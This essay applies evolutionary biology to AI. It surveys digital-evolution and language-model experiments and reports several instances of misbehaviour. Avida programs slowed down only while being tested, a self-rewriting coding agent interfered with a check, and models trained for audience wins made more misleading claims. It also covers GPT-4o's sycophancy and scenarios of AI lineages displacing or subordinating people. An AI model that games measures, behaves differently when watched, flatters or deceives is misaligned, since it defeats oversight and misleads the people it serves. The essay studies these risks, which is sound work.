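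Few former partners had become parasites, which surprised Sachs and colleagues because theory had predicted that cheats would take over easily. They infer either that mutualisms are robust or that those that turn parasitic don't last. The second possibility makes the record much less reassuring, because if hosts usually died out when their partners became parasites, only the successful partnerships would be left to count. The sample is also small because it includes only bacteria with sequenced genomes.

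Drew and colleagues agree that such shifts appear to be rare in nature, but describe a possible recent one. The bacterium that causes Q fever seems to descend from harmless partners that ticks passed to their offspring. It may have become dangerous after it evolved ways to infect animals with backbones, survive outside a host and travel through the air. Each of these abilities would have made it less dependent on any particular tick.

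When mutualisms break down, independence is the most common recorded outcome, and it seems to require an alternative to the old partner. Plants gave up their fungi for good only if they had found other partners in the soil or another way of getting nutrients, as carnivorous plants do by digesting insects. *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* (2020) finds evidence for the broader prediction that less dependent partners return to independence more often. In Mohseni's bargaining model, cooperation also ends when a partner can do well enough alone.

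A species can become a worse partner even when being less helpful brings it no advantage. *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum* explains that bacteria which spend part of their lives in the soil are under selection there too, and that adapting to the soil can make them worse at living with plants. AI systems that interacted mostly with other AI systems could become less helpful to people in the same way. This could happen without any selection against helping people, as long as there was very little selection for it.

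A partner's departure is usually the mildest way for a partnership to end in nature, but it could be the most dangerous with AI systems, so the comparison with bacteria is misleading here. A bacterium that leaves a soybean lives on dead matter in the soil and doesn't compete with the plant for sunlight. The plant loses a service and can often find another supplier. Independent AI systems would still need land and energy, so people might lose much more than the systems' help.

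### Why parasites rarely exterminate their hosts

Boudry sees some reassurance even in hostile relationships. He points out that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, that viruses often become less lethal, and that arms races between species rarely end with one side winning permanently. One reason is that a parasite that kills its host too quickly loses its means of spreading.

Suppose a mild strain of a disease infects one new person a week for 10 weeks, while a harsh strain infects four a week but kills its host after two weeks. The mild strain causes 10 new infections and the harsh one 8, so the mild strain displaces the harsh one once uninfected people become scarce. But if each strain can keep infecting people at its usual rate for one more week after leaving the host, for example in drinking water, the mild strain causes 11 infections and the harsh one 12, which gives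 the harsh strain the advantage.

Drew and colleagues note that diseases carried by water or insects can escape this trade-off, because they can spread from a host who is too sick to move around. They add that selection for mildness is stronger when a parasite has few alternative hosts. A fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has probably driven dozens of species extinct. It could keep spreading as its victims became rare because it also lives on species that tolerate it.

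An AI lineage with several sources of income is like that fungus. If it earns most of its upkeep from other AI systems, or from a small number of rich owners, the ruin of everyone else barely affects its growth. Mildness also takes time to evolve. While there are plenty of people left to infect, the harsh strain in the example spreads much faster, because it infects its eight people in only two weeks.

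The survival of a species is a low standard. Smallpox persisted for centuries and killed about three in ten of the people it infected, but it did not drive humans extinct.

The comparison fails altogether if AI systems compete with people instead of living off them. A parasite is harmed when its host dies, but when a competitor dies out, the surviving species has more resources for itself. In Gause's experiments, the winning species of *Paramecium* had more food after the other died out.

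### Humans and AI as one individual

Partners can also become so dependent on each other that they stop being separate organisms. In a *major evolutionary transition in individuality*, entities that used to reproduce on their own become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. Two unrelated microbes merged to form the first complex cell, and mitochondria are the remnants of one of them. Later, single cells joined to form animals and plants.

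Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence between people and AI could lead to a merger like the one that produced the complex cell. They acknowledge that the question is speculative.

In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers mergers in which one partner came from the other. He calls them "autogenic" because the new part originates inside the lineage that later absorbs it. AI would qualify, since people made it. Rainey thinks biologists could easily overlook such a transition, because at first the new part looks like a tool.

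A lineage can also produce its own parasites. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, the cells of a few cancers now pass from one animal to another. Each of these cancers descends from an animal that died long ago, but it evolves as a parasite of that animal's species.

Rainey describes three ways in which AI could become part of human evolution:

- AI systems that don't reproduce, but persist and improve through retraining, change which people do well and have children. Rainey puts today's large language models in this group.
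- AI lineages that reproduce and evolve on their own become tied to people, as the two microbes became tied to each other. They could have conflicting interests along the way, so the relationship would need sanctions or partner choice.
- Children inherit AI systems from their parents as part of their upbringing, under some stable rule, as Rainey had already suggested in 2023.

The first is not enough for a transition. For humans and AI to form a new individual, human-AI pairs would have to produce new pairs, and the pairs themselves would have to meet Lewontin's conditions.

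These conditions are hard to meet, even when people use AI heavily. If a hundred million families use the same chatbot, their children inherit nothing from it that distinguishes one family from another. A personal system would also have to stay recognizably the same through the 25 to 120 AI generations in one human generation. If each retraining kept 95% of whatever was distinctive about a family's system, about 28% would be left after 25 retrainings and 0.2% after 120.

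Rainey's other example, companies, avoids this problem. Companies compete and differ, but they don't normally have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff. The new company would resemble its parent, and market competition could select among such companies. Franchises already come close to this, but they copy an operating manual instead of an AI system.

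This route seems more likely than inheritance within families because it doesn't require children to grow up first or a government to mandate it. Rainey expects that such companies would hire, train and keep people to the extent that they followed the AI system's routines. Disobedient employees could leave, but they would have fewer places to go if these companies outgrew the others.

People could lose their independence in a merger with AI. Rainey notes that in every known transition the parts gave up much of their autonomy. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, which descends from its partner. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection acting on the merged whole would favour whichever part coordinated it best.

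Mitochondria are numerous and have had a secure place in the cell for more than a billion years, but they cannot live independently. A merger could therefore keep humans and AI together and still be a disaster for people who want to run their own lives. Whether it happens depends partly on politics. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* presents governance as the deciding factor, and a parliament could refuse to pass a law that gave every child a hereditary AI system.

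### Whether people hold something AI systems can't replace

In most of the stable partnerships described here, the larger and slower partner controls something that the faster one can't easily get elsewhere. Legumes control the sugar and oxygen that reach a nodule. Plants make the sugars and fats that root fungi live on, and an animal's eggs are the only way for its inherited bacteria to reach the next generation. Sachs and colleagues think that hosts did more than bacteria to drive the evolution of strict inheritance. Female stinkbugs, for example, have organs that put bacteria on their eggs.

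Evolving slowly can help a partner get a good deal, through the Red King effect, but it wouldn't help a soybean that had nothing to offer. The soybean also makes up for evolving slowly by cutting off oxygen within two days, long before its bacteria could evolve a way around the sanction. People likewise don't have to evolve as fast as AI systems, but their institutions would need to detect and punish harmful variants within about one AI generation, which may be as short as three months.

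At present, people hold resources that AI systems need. They own the data centres, run the power stations and chip factories, and decide what to buy. They can also shut down an AI system or change the law that governs it, much as they can decide which dogs to breed.

But these resources are harder to use as a sanction than a soybean's. One plant controls all its roots, whereas if one company or country cuts off an AI lineage, another may be willing to run it. Electricity is also hard to withhold selectively, because switching off a data centre stops every system in it. For people's control to work like the soybean's sanction, most suppliers would have to act together and be able to cut off individual variants.

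AI systems' dependence on people may be temporary. The soybean's bacteria can't photosynthesize, and the soybean isn't helping them gain that ability. But AI companies want their systems to design chips, write software and eventually operate factories, because this would be very profitable. AI systems now need people for each of these jobs.

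## Experiments with evolving programs and populations of AI agents

Researchers can rerun the evolution of computer programs under different rules, which they can't do with soybeans and their bacteria. They set up a population, decide what lets its members multiply, and see which traits spread. These experiments can show whether selfish or cooperative behaviour arises when nobody designs it, and how much the outcome depends on the rules the researchers chose.

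### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes what happened when he released a program into a simulated computer called Tierra. The program had 80 instructions and did nothing except copy itself. Copying sometimes introduced errors, so the descendants varied. They competed for processor time and memory, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains. When memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs, usually starting with the oldest. Tierra was a small-scale ecosystem scenario because Ray rewarded no particular behaviour.

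Parasites soon evolved. They were only 45 instructions long because they had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. With the same running time, a parasite can make nearly 1.8 copies for each one its host makes. But parasites couldn't multiply without hosts nearby, so they became rarer when their hosts did. Resistant hosts then evolved, and so did programs that took over the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. The remaining programs were close relatives, and some evolved to copy themselves only in groups. Later, cheats evolved and exploited these groups.

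The same rules produced both selfishness and cooperation. The cooperation arose among nearly identical programs, as kin selection would predict, so it is weak evidence about whether AI systems would cooperate with people.

The parasites also depended on Ray's decision to let programs in Tierra read and run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. In a later system called Avida, each program has private memory, according to Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) in *Digital Red Queen*. A program there can't borrow a neighbour's copying code unless the experimenter changes the rules.

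Avida also gives programs extra running time for performing calculations that the experimenter chooses to reward, much as a breeder selects for chosen traits. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. The most difficult operation they rewarded evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. The rewards therefore affected which abilities arose, as well as which ones spread.

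### When selection exploits the measure

People who breed programs often get something other than what they wanted. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected examples from other researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to walk or crawl, but some evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. In another, the tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order. Evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order.

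The example closest to AI safety comes from Avida. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent programs from evolving to multiply faster. He measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because some programs evolved to multiply slowly or not at all in the test and quickly outside it. Making the test more like normal conditions helped but did not solve the problem.

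Avida's programs came to behave differently in Ofria's test because it removed fast programs only if they were also fast while he measured them. The programs were short lists of instructions with no motives, so this example weakens Boudry and Friederich's charge that a Darwinian account of deceptive AI is circular.

However, researchers remember and retell surprising results, so a collection of anecdotes can't show how often selection exploits a measure. The researchers in these cases also noticed what had gone wrong, but a subtle fault in an AI system might be harder to recognize than a falling tower.

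### Programs that begin to copy themselves

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written self-copying program. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without one. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a very simple language. In every round, they paired the strings at random, joined each pair and ran it as a single program that could rewrite itself. They then separated the halves and returned them to the soup, without rewarding any result.

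Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They did so about as often when the team turned off random mutation. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds, so the copiers were probably not there from the start. When the team put one hand-written copier into the soup, its copies took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. A new copier can easily disappear, because other programs may overwrite it before it has made many copies.

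Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, later disputed this in *BFF*. They used a test that recognizes individual copiers, whereas the original experiment could detect copiers only after they had taken over. They also compared the soup with simpler ways of searching.

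| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Completely random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with about half of them working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, plus a byte value that helps to line up copies | 94,000 |

A well-chosen random search found copiers much faster than the soup did. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the more complex kinds of copying between programs, copiers still appeared but no longer took over. Interaction helped copiers spread but wasn't needed to produce the first one.

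A lineage started by an AI agent that copied itself might likewise die out early, as most of the hand-written copiers apparently did.

The original team also tried a language with only one instruction, called SUBLEQ. The shortest copier they could write in it was 60 bytes long, and none arose by itself in billions of executions. But when the team added a copier, it often took over. Large AI models take up billions of bytes, so no random process would assemble one. An AI agent that can write code and use a network, however, could deliberately copy existing weights.

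### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved a coding agent through deliberate redesign instead of random mutation. The agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Only the software changed, while the weights of the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed.

At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its earlier attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then gives the new agent a programming test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick agents with higher scores and fewer offspring.

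After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved software solved 59.5% of problems, compared with 19% for the original software.

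Zhang and colleagues found that progress soon slowed if the original agent designed all the new ones, and that it also suffered if the system kept only the latest working agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so keeping only improvements would have eliminated that lineage. In Harris's theory of self-designed successors, too, a program's own fitness can be a poor guide to its descendants' fitness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to this method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides selection using a measure for a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

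Boudry pointed out that people remained the breeders because they chose the tests. The agents also could not edit the rule for selecting parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such a system may still have to pass tests that people chose. Humans would lose much more control if it could change the tests too.

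Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, although one of their agents interfered with a check, as Lo and Zhao recounted. Zhang's team warns that the process could amplify misalignment over generations if the tests leave out safety. They also suggest adding safety to the tests so that the process can improve it. But selection would then act on measured safety, which may differ from actual safety, just as Ofria's measured speeds differed from the real ones.

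### An arms race in Core War

The coding agents took a fixed test, but companies compete with rivals that are also improving. Kumar and colleagues studied this kind of competition in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified warriors, and the experimenters looked for one that could beat the champions of earlier rounds.

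The experimenters' scoring rule divides points equally among the warriors still running at each moment. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5, whereas each would have got 1 if neither had crashed. The rule therefore rewards destroying an opponent, so it isn't surprising that aggressive programs evolved.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of them, but each evolved warrior alone beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because it had adapted to one opponent. In 96 separate runs where evolution continued over many rounds, warriors became better against opponents they had never met. One of the best beat or tied with 84.5% of human-written warriors.

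Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike, though their code did not become more alike. If this happened with AI products, companies with different designs could end up selling systems that behave similarly, and buyers who disliked that behaviour would have few alternatives. But the trend in Core War was weak. Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs, and they estimate that full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

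The warriors that did best usually ran many threads (parts of a program that run side by side). An opponent has to stop every thread to destroy the warrior. This resembles Hendrycks's worry that competition favours systems that are hard to switch off, but here the scoring rule directly rewarded staying on.

When each new warrior had to beat only the previous champion, evolution often produced cycles in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Testing against up to ten earlier champions cut these cycles by 77%. Similarly, a developer who tests AI systems only for the latest problem could bring back an old one.

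### Generosity among language models

Evolution in Core War could hardly favour cooperation, because a warrior gained nothing by helping another. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a game in which everybody can gain. Twelve agents running the same language model each start with 10 units. In every round, the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair may give units to the other, which receives twice the amount given. If an agent gives away 5 of its 10 units, its partner ends up with 20, so the group gains 5 units overall but the giver falls behind its partner.

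No two agents meet twice, so an agent can't repay a partner directly. But givers see how the recipient behaved in the previous round, and how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved before that, which allows cooperation through reputation. Under Nowak's condition, reputation can sustain giving at this exchange rate if agents know their partners' reputations more than half the time.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. Selection therefore acts on short written strategies, while the model's weights never change. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models current in 2024, with ten generations per run.

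Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richest on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In the best run for each model, the share that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Strategies also became more elaborate. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent calculated its gifts from a weighted average of three agents' past behaviour, with a separate rule for anyone who had given very little.

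Claude failed to establish cooperation in two of its five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% in those runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society is bound to fail if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to locate such a threshold, but a tipping point would fit the models by Lo and Zhao and by Mohseni.

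The option to punish also affected models differently. Vallinder and Hughes let agents spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. Claude societies became richer, though they used punishment in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and made themselves much poorer.

It is less clear that selection caused the cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If each model tends to change strategies in a particular direction, giving could rise or fall even if survival were random. In terms of the Price equation, the change between parent and offspring may have mattered more than the covariance. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that testing this would require another experiment. Pilgrim and colleagues included runs with random removal in their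 simulated market, so their evidence for selection is stronger.

The result also doesn't show that Claude agents would outcompete GPT-4o agents, because each society contained only one model. If generous agents had shared a society with agents running a less generous model, the generous ones might have become the poorest and disappeared.

Cooperation among AI agents isn't necessarily good for people. For example, Vallinder and Hughes note that agents from different companies could collude to manipulate prices. They ask how to produce agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude against it. Their game cannot test this because it has no outsiders for the agents to harm.

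### Tournaments of the repeated dilemma

Other researchers have put language models into evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked models to write complete aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in words. The researchers turned these into computer programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by its opposite, so a cooperative player sometimes seemed to cheat. The more successful attitudes then became more common in the population. The model that wrote the strategies partly determined which attitude succeeded.

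*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, published in 2026, applies the same method to four newer models from three companies. Its starting hypothesis is that better reasoning will help aggressive strategies and so reduce the advantage cooperative ones have had. This is plausible because a cleverer strategy could identify opponents that never retaliate, but better reasoning could also help cooperators recognize such a strategy and stop helping it.

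*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) let models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose each move themselves, in populations that also contained well-known strategies such as copying the opponent's last move. It reports seven tournaments and almost 32,000 decisions. Each company's models had a distinct style. Google's exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones, while OpenAI's tended to keep cooperating even when that went badly for them.

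The organizers influenced these results by deciding how long matches were likely to last. The chance of another round after each one was 90%, 75% or 25%, depending on the tournament. In the earlier example, where each side gives up 2 units to provide 6, repetition can sustain cooperation only if that chance is above a third. With those payoffs, cooperation could last in the 90% and 75% tournaments but not in the 25% ones. A trait that looks admirable in one tournament can therefore get the same model eliminated in another.

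### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In all the language-model experiments above, selection acted on prompts, strategies or surrounding software. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead let an audience's choices change the model's weights. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of messages about a product, an election candidate or a news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, then chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained each model to write more like its winning messages. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought.

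They then compared the trained models with the untrained ones and used GPT-4o to look for misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
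| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Both models also became more likely to use populist language in election messages and to encourage harmful behaviour on social media.

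The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger and neater than it was. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of social media posts. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Comparing results within each model still mostly supports the conclusion, with exceptions. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more contests, so success with customers can't fully explain the change. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

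El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). The simulated customers were therefore a reasonable guide to what persuades people, at least for this task.

The audience saw only the messages, not the facts behind them, so false claims carried no penalty. Buyers who could check the claims might have had a different effect. Vallinder and Hughes mention a 2024 experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which AI agents ran restaurants in a virtual town and competed for AI customers, who left feedback. The competition improved quality. The two experiments differ in many ways, but together they fit the pattern in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, where accuracy spread when mistakes cost money and collapsed when they didn't.

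### Worlds in which agents can die

A few researchers have built worlds in which language-model agents need resources to survive. Vallinder and Hughes cite work by Dai and colleagues (2024), whose agents formed social contracts that extended cooperation to larger groups. In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami described a harsher world, in which agents used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather food, share it, attack one another or reproduce. They often shared and reproduced when food was plentiful. When food was very scarce, the strongest models attacked others in more than 80% of cases.

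Masumori and Ikegami trace this behaviour to what the models learned in training, although it may look like selfishness produced by evolution. Human writing contains many stories about people fighting over food, and an agent can imitate them in its first generation, before selection has had any effect. To show that selection favours attacks, an experiment would have to start with agents that differ in how readily they attack, let them pass that difference to their offspring, and measure whether those that attack more readily leave more offspring.

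### Whose choices the results reflect

The experiments differ in what a successful variant passes on and in what the rules reward.

| Experiment | What successors inherit | What the rules reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A whole program | Copying quickly and avoiding deletion |
| Core War | A whole program | Outlasting opponents |
| Self-rewriting coding agents | Software around a fixed model | Passing programming tests |
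| Pilgrim and colleagues' markets | Prompts | Profit |
| Donor game | Written strategies | Having more units than others |
| Messages to audiences | Weights | Being the preferred message |

Selection on prompts and strategies can only choose among things the model can already do, and it is easy to undo by replacing the text. A change in weights can affect a model's behavior in every conversation, including on subjects unrelated to the competition. El and Zou's experiment is therefore closest to the kind of selection that would matter most, but it went through only one round of training, so it can't show whether misleading claims would keep increasing, level off or provoke a backlash from the audience.

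In most cases, the experimenter's rules rewarded the traits that spread. Aggression spread in Core War, for example, because survivors shared the points. This supports Boudry's view that breeders shape the outcome. But the results can still surprise the experimenter. Nobody asked for parasites in Tierra, programs that multiplied slowly only when Ofria tested them, or a sales pitch that included an invented material.

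Cooperation depended on payoffs, but the donor game shows that the model's starting tendencies also mattered. All three models faced the same rules, and only one often became more cooperative. This is encouraging for developers who want helpful systems, because it suggests that training can affect the outcome of selection, at least over ten generations. It doesn't show that such tendencies would survive hundreds of generations, or competition with models that lack them.

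Most of these experiments contain no humans, and none includes humans as a population that can shrink. El and Zou's simulated customers never run out of money, learn to distrust a seller or leave the market. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe a related gap in mathematical models of mixed human-AI populations, which often place AI agents with fixed behaviour among people who adapt. The experiments can therefore help show which AI variant wins, but not whether AI systems as a whole would displace people.

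Testing Lo and Zhao's model would require customers whose numbers and wealth depend on how AI agents treat them, and agents that need income from those customers to keep running. Sellers that misled customers might then ruin their own market, but they might also do very well if they could move on to new customers or start selling to one another.

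## Observations of AI systems in use

AI systems on the market already earn money from customers and lose hardware when customers leave, unlike the agents in most of these experiments. But nobody controls the conditions, so it is harder to tell why one system spreads and another disappears. The best records cover open-weight models, which developers publish on the website Hugging Face, often noting which earlier model they started from. Researchers have used these notes to draw family trees of the models.

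### What open models inherit

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models. Developers make new models from old ones in four main ways:

- Fine-tuning: they train the parent further on new data.
- Adapters: they leave the parent's weights alone and train a small add-on.
- Quantization: they store the weights less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.
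- Merging: they combine the weights of several parents.

One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants, and its family tree spanned five generations. Only two of its 18 children had children of their own. A few other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

Laufer and his colleagues treated a model's labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. Members of the same family had more similar labels than models chosen at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. If each child changed a random tenth of its labels, it would share 90% of them with its parent and about 81% with a sibling. Siblings are more alike because developers tend to make the same changes to all of them.

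Licences changed from parent to child model in 15% of cases, mostly from ones that restrict how people may use the model to ones that don't. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the licence, but developers often relabel the descendants with licences that have no such terms. A child's description is also about half as long as its parent's on average.

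Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits explain these trends. Their evidence covers changes between parent and child models, but doesn't show that models with looser licences have more descendants. A rule that protects outsiders could therefore disappear even if it didn't reduce the number of a model's descendants, because the people who copy the model don't bother to keep it.

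Labels are only a crude equivalent of genes, since changing a model's licence doesn't change how it behaves. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) studied a trait closer to an ability, whether a model handles images as well as text. Developers labelled 66% of the models fine-tuned from image-capable models as image-capable too, compared with 0.2% of those fine-tuned from text-only models. Of the fine-tuned models that could handle images, 94.5% had a parent that could.

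The ability to handle images came mostly from a few founding models. When developers fine-tuned one image-handling model into another, the parent was the same model in 28% of recorded cases and one of the top three in 49%. Biologists call this a founder effect, in which a population descended from a few individuals inherits their traits whether or not those traits were the best available. If harmful or helpful tendencies spread in the same way, the makers of a few popular base models would have far more influence than the thousands of people who adapt them.

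But the records omit many links between models. About 60% of the image-handling models had no recorded parent, although Cebrian notes that many such models reuse a text model as a component. Developers also train models on text written by other models, and family trees don't record this. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in the documented cases, models generated over 98% of the data that leading developers used to align their systems.

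### Which open models multiply

Reproduction among open-source models is extremely unequal. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.56 million records up to February 2026 and found 685,139 models with recorded relatives. About 624,000 of these descended from another model, but fewer than 5% of those had descendants of their own. Nearly 44% of the network belonged to a single connected group built around a few popular base models.

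Wei and colleagues also asked whether new models replace their parents. For the 90 days after a model's release, they counted the later models that built on it alone (X), on its parent alone (Z) and on both (Y):

disruption = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

If three later models build on a new model, two on its parent and one on both, the score is (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. The average was −0.53, and the most common score was close to −1, so developers usually kept using the parent.

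However, a low score doesn't reliably indicate failure, because every sibling released during those 90 days counts against the newcomer. Suppose a parent has ten children at about the same time, and each soon has two of its own. Each child then scores (2 − 9)/11, or −0.64, even though together they have produced 20 new models and the parent produced only ten.

One lineage of models can overtake another quickly. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 1% of new fine-tuned and adapted models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%.

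For every 99 new models with other ancestors, the number descended from Qwen therefore rose from 1 to about 220 in 25 months. This ratio grew on average by a factor of about 1.9 every three months, compared with 1.07 per cycle for the self-directed variant in the earlier example. Selection among open models can clearly be strong enough to matter within a few years.

It is less clear what selection among these models favors. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to pick the best model available. Alibaba also released many small models that run on cheap hardware, and in February 2026 six of them had as many downloads as all the models from six rival organizations combined. Neither better performance nor the ability to run on cheap hardware depends on whether a model benefits anyone other than the person who downloads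 it.

When users choose AI models for performance, other traits can spread too. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models. Models whose makers had disclosed their training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022, but only 39% in 2025. Few users are likely to have wanted less disclosure. They probably chose models for their capabilities, and the makers of the most capable models increasingly kept their training data secret.

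Downloads and descendants are only rough measures of fitness as defined here. A company can download a model once and run it on thousands of chips, while an automatic testing program may download a model every day and hardly use it. Each developer's share of downloads also depends on who gets credit for a model. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 16.4% of downloads to a community that repackages other developers' models, and only 4.6% to Qwen itself.

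### Turnover among the leading models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models secret, so no public family tree shows how these models are related. But outsiders can see how quickly the models replace one another. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a capability index and records which model leads. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

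Some of these changes may not be real, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, even one within the margin of error. The index leader also doesn't necessarily have the most customers. But companies seem to be replacing their products faster. The table combines Epoch's release dates with the ChatGPT retirement dates in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Model | Released | Retired from ChatGPT | Time between |
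|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |

After OpenAI retired these models from ChatGPT, it still let other companies pay to use them in their own software, so retirement wasn't the equivalent of death. A retired model's lineage also continues if a successor inherits from it.

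Models also increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Epoch AI found a smaller change in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

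Anthropic's figure is self-reported and measures the amount of code, not its importance. Thousands of lines of routine code may affect the next model less than one decision about what to train it on. People still decide what to build and which model to release. Even so, the figure makes theoretical models in which AI systems design their successors more relevant, because a weakness in code written by one Claude model could now affect the training of the next.

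### What users reward

ChatGPT is an unusually clear case of users' approval changing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI soon withdrew the update and acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

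In a longer account, OpenAI explains that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the flattery. It also concedes, in a passage quoted by Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. User approval therefore seems to have removed some of the pressure against an existing tendency.

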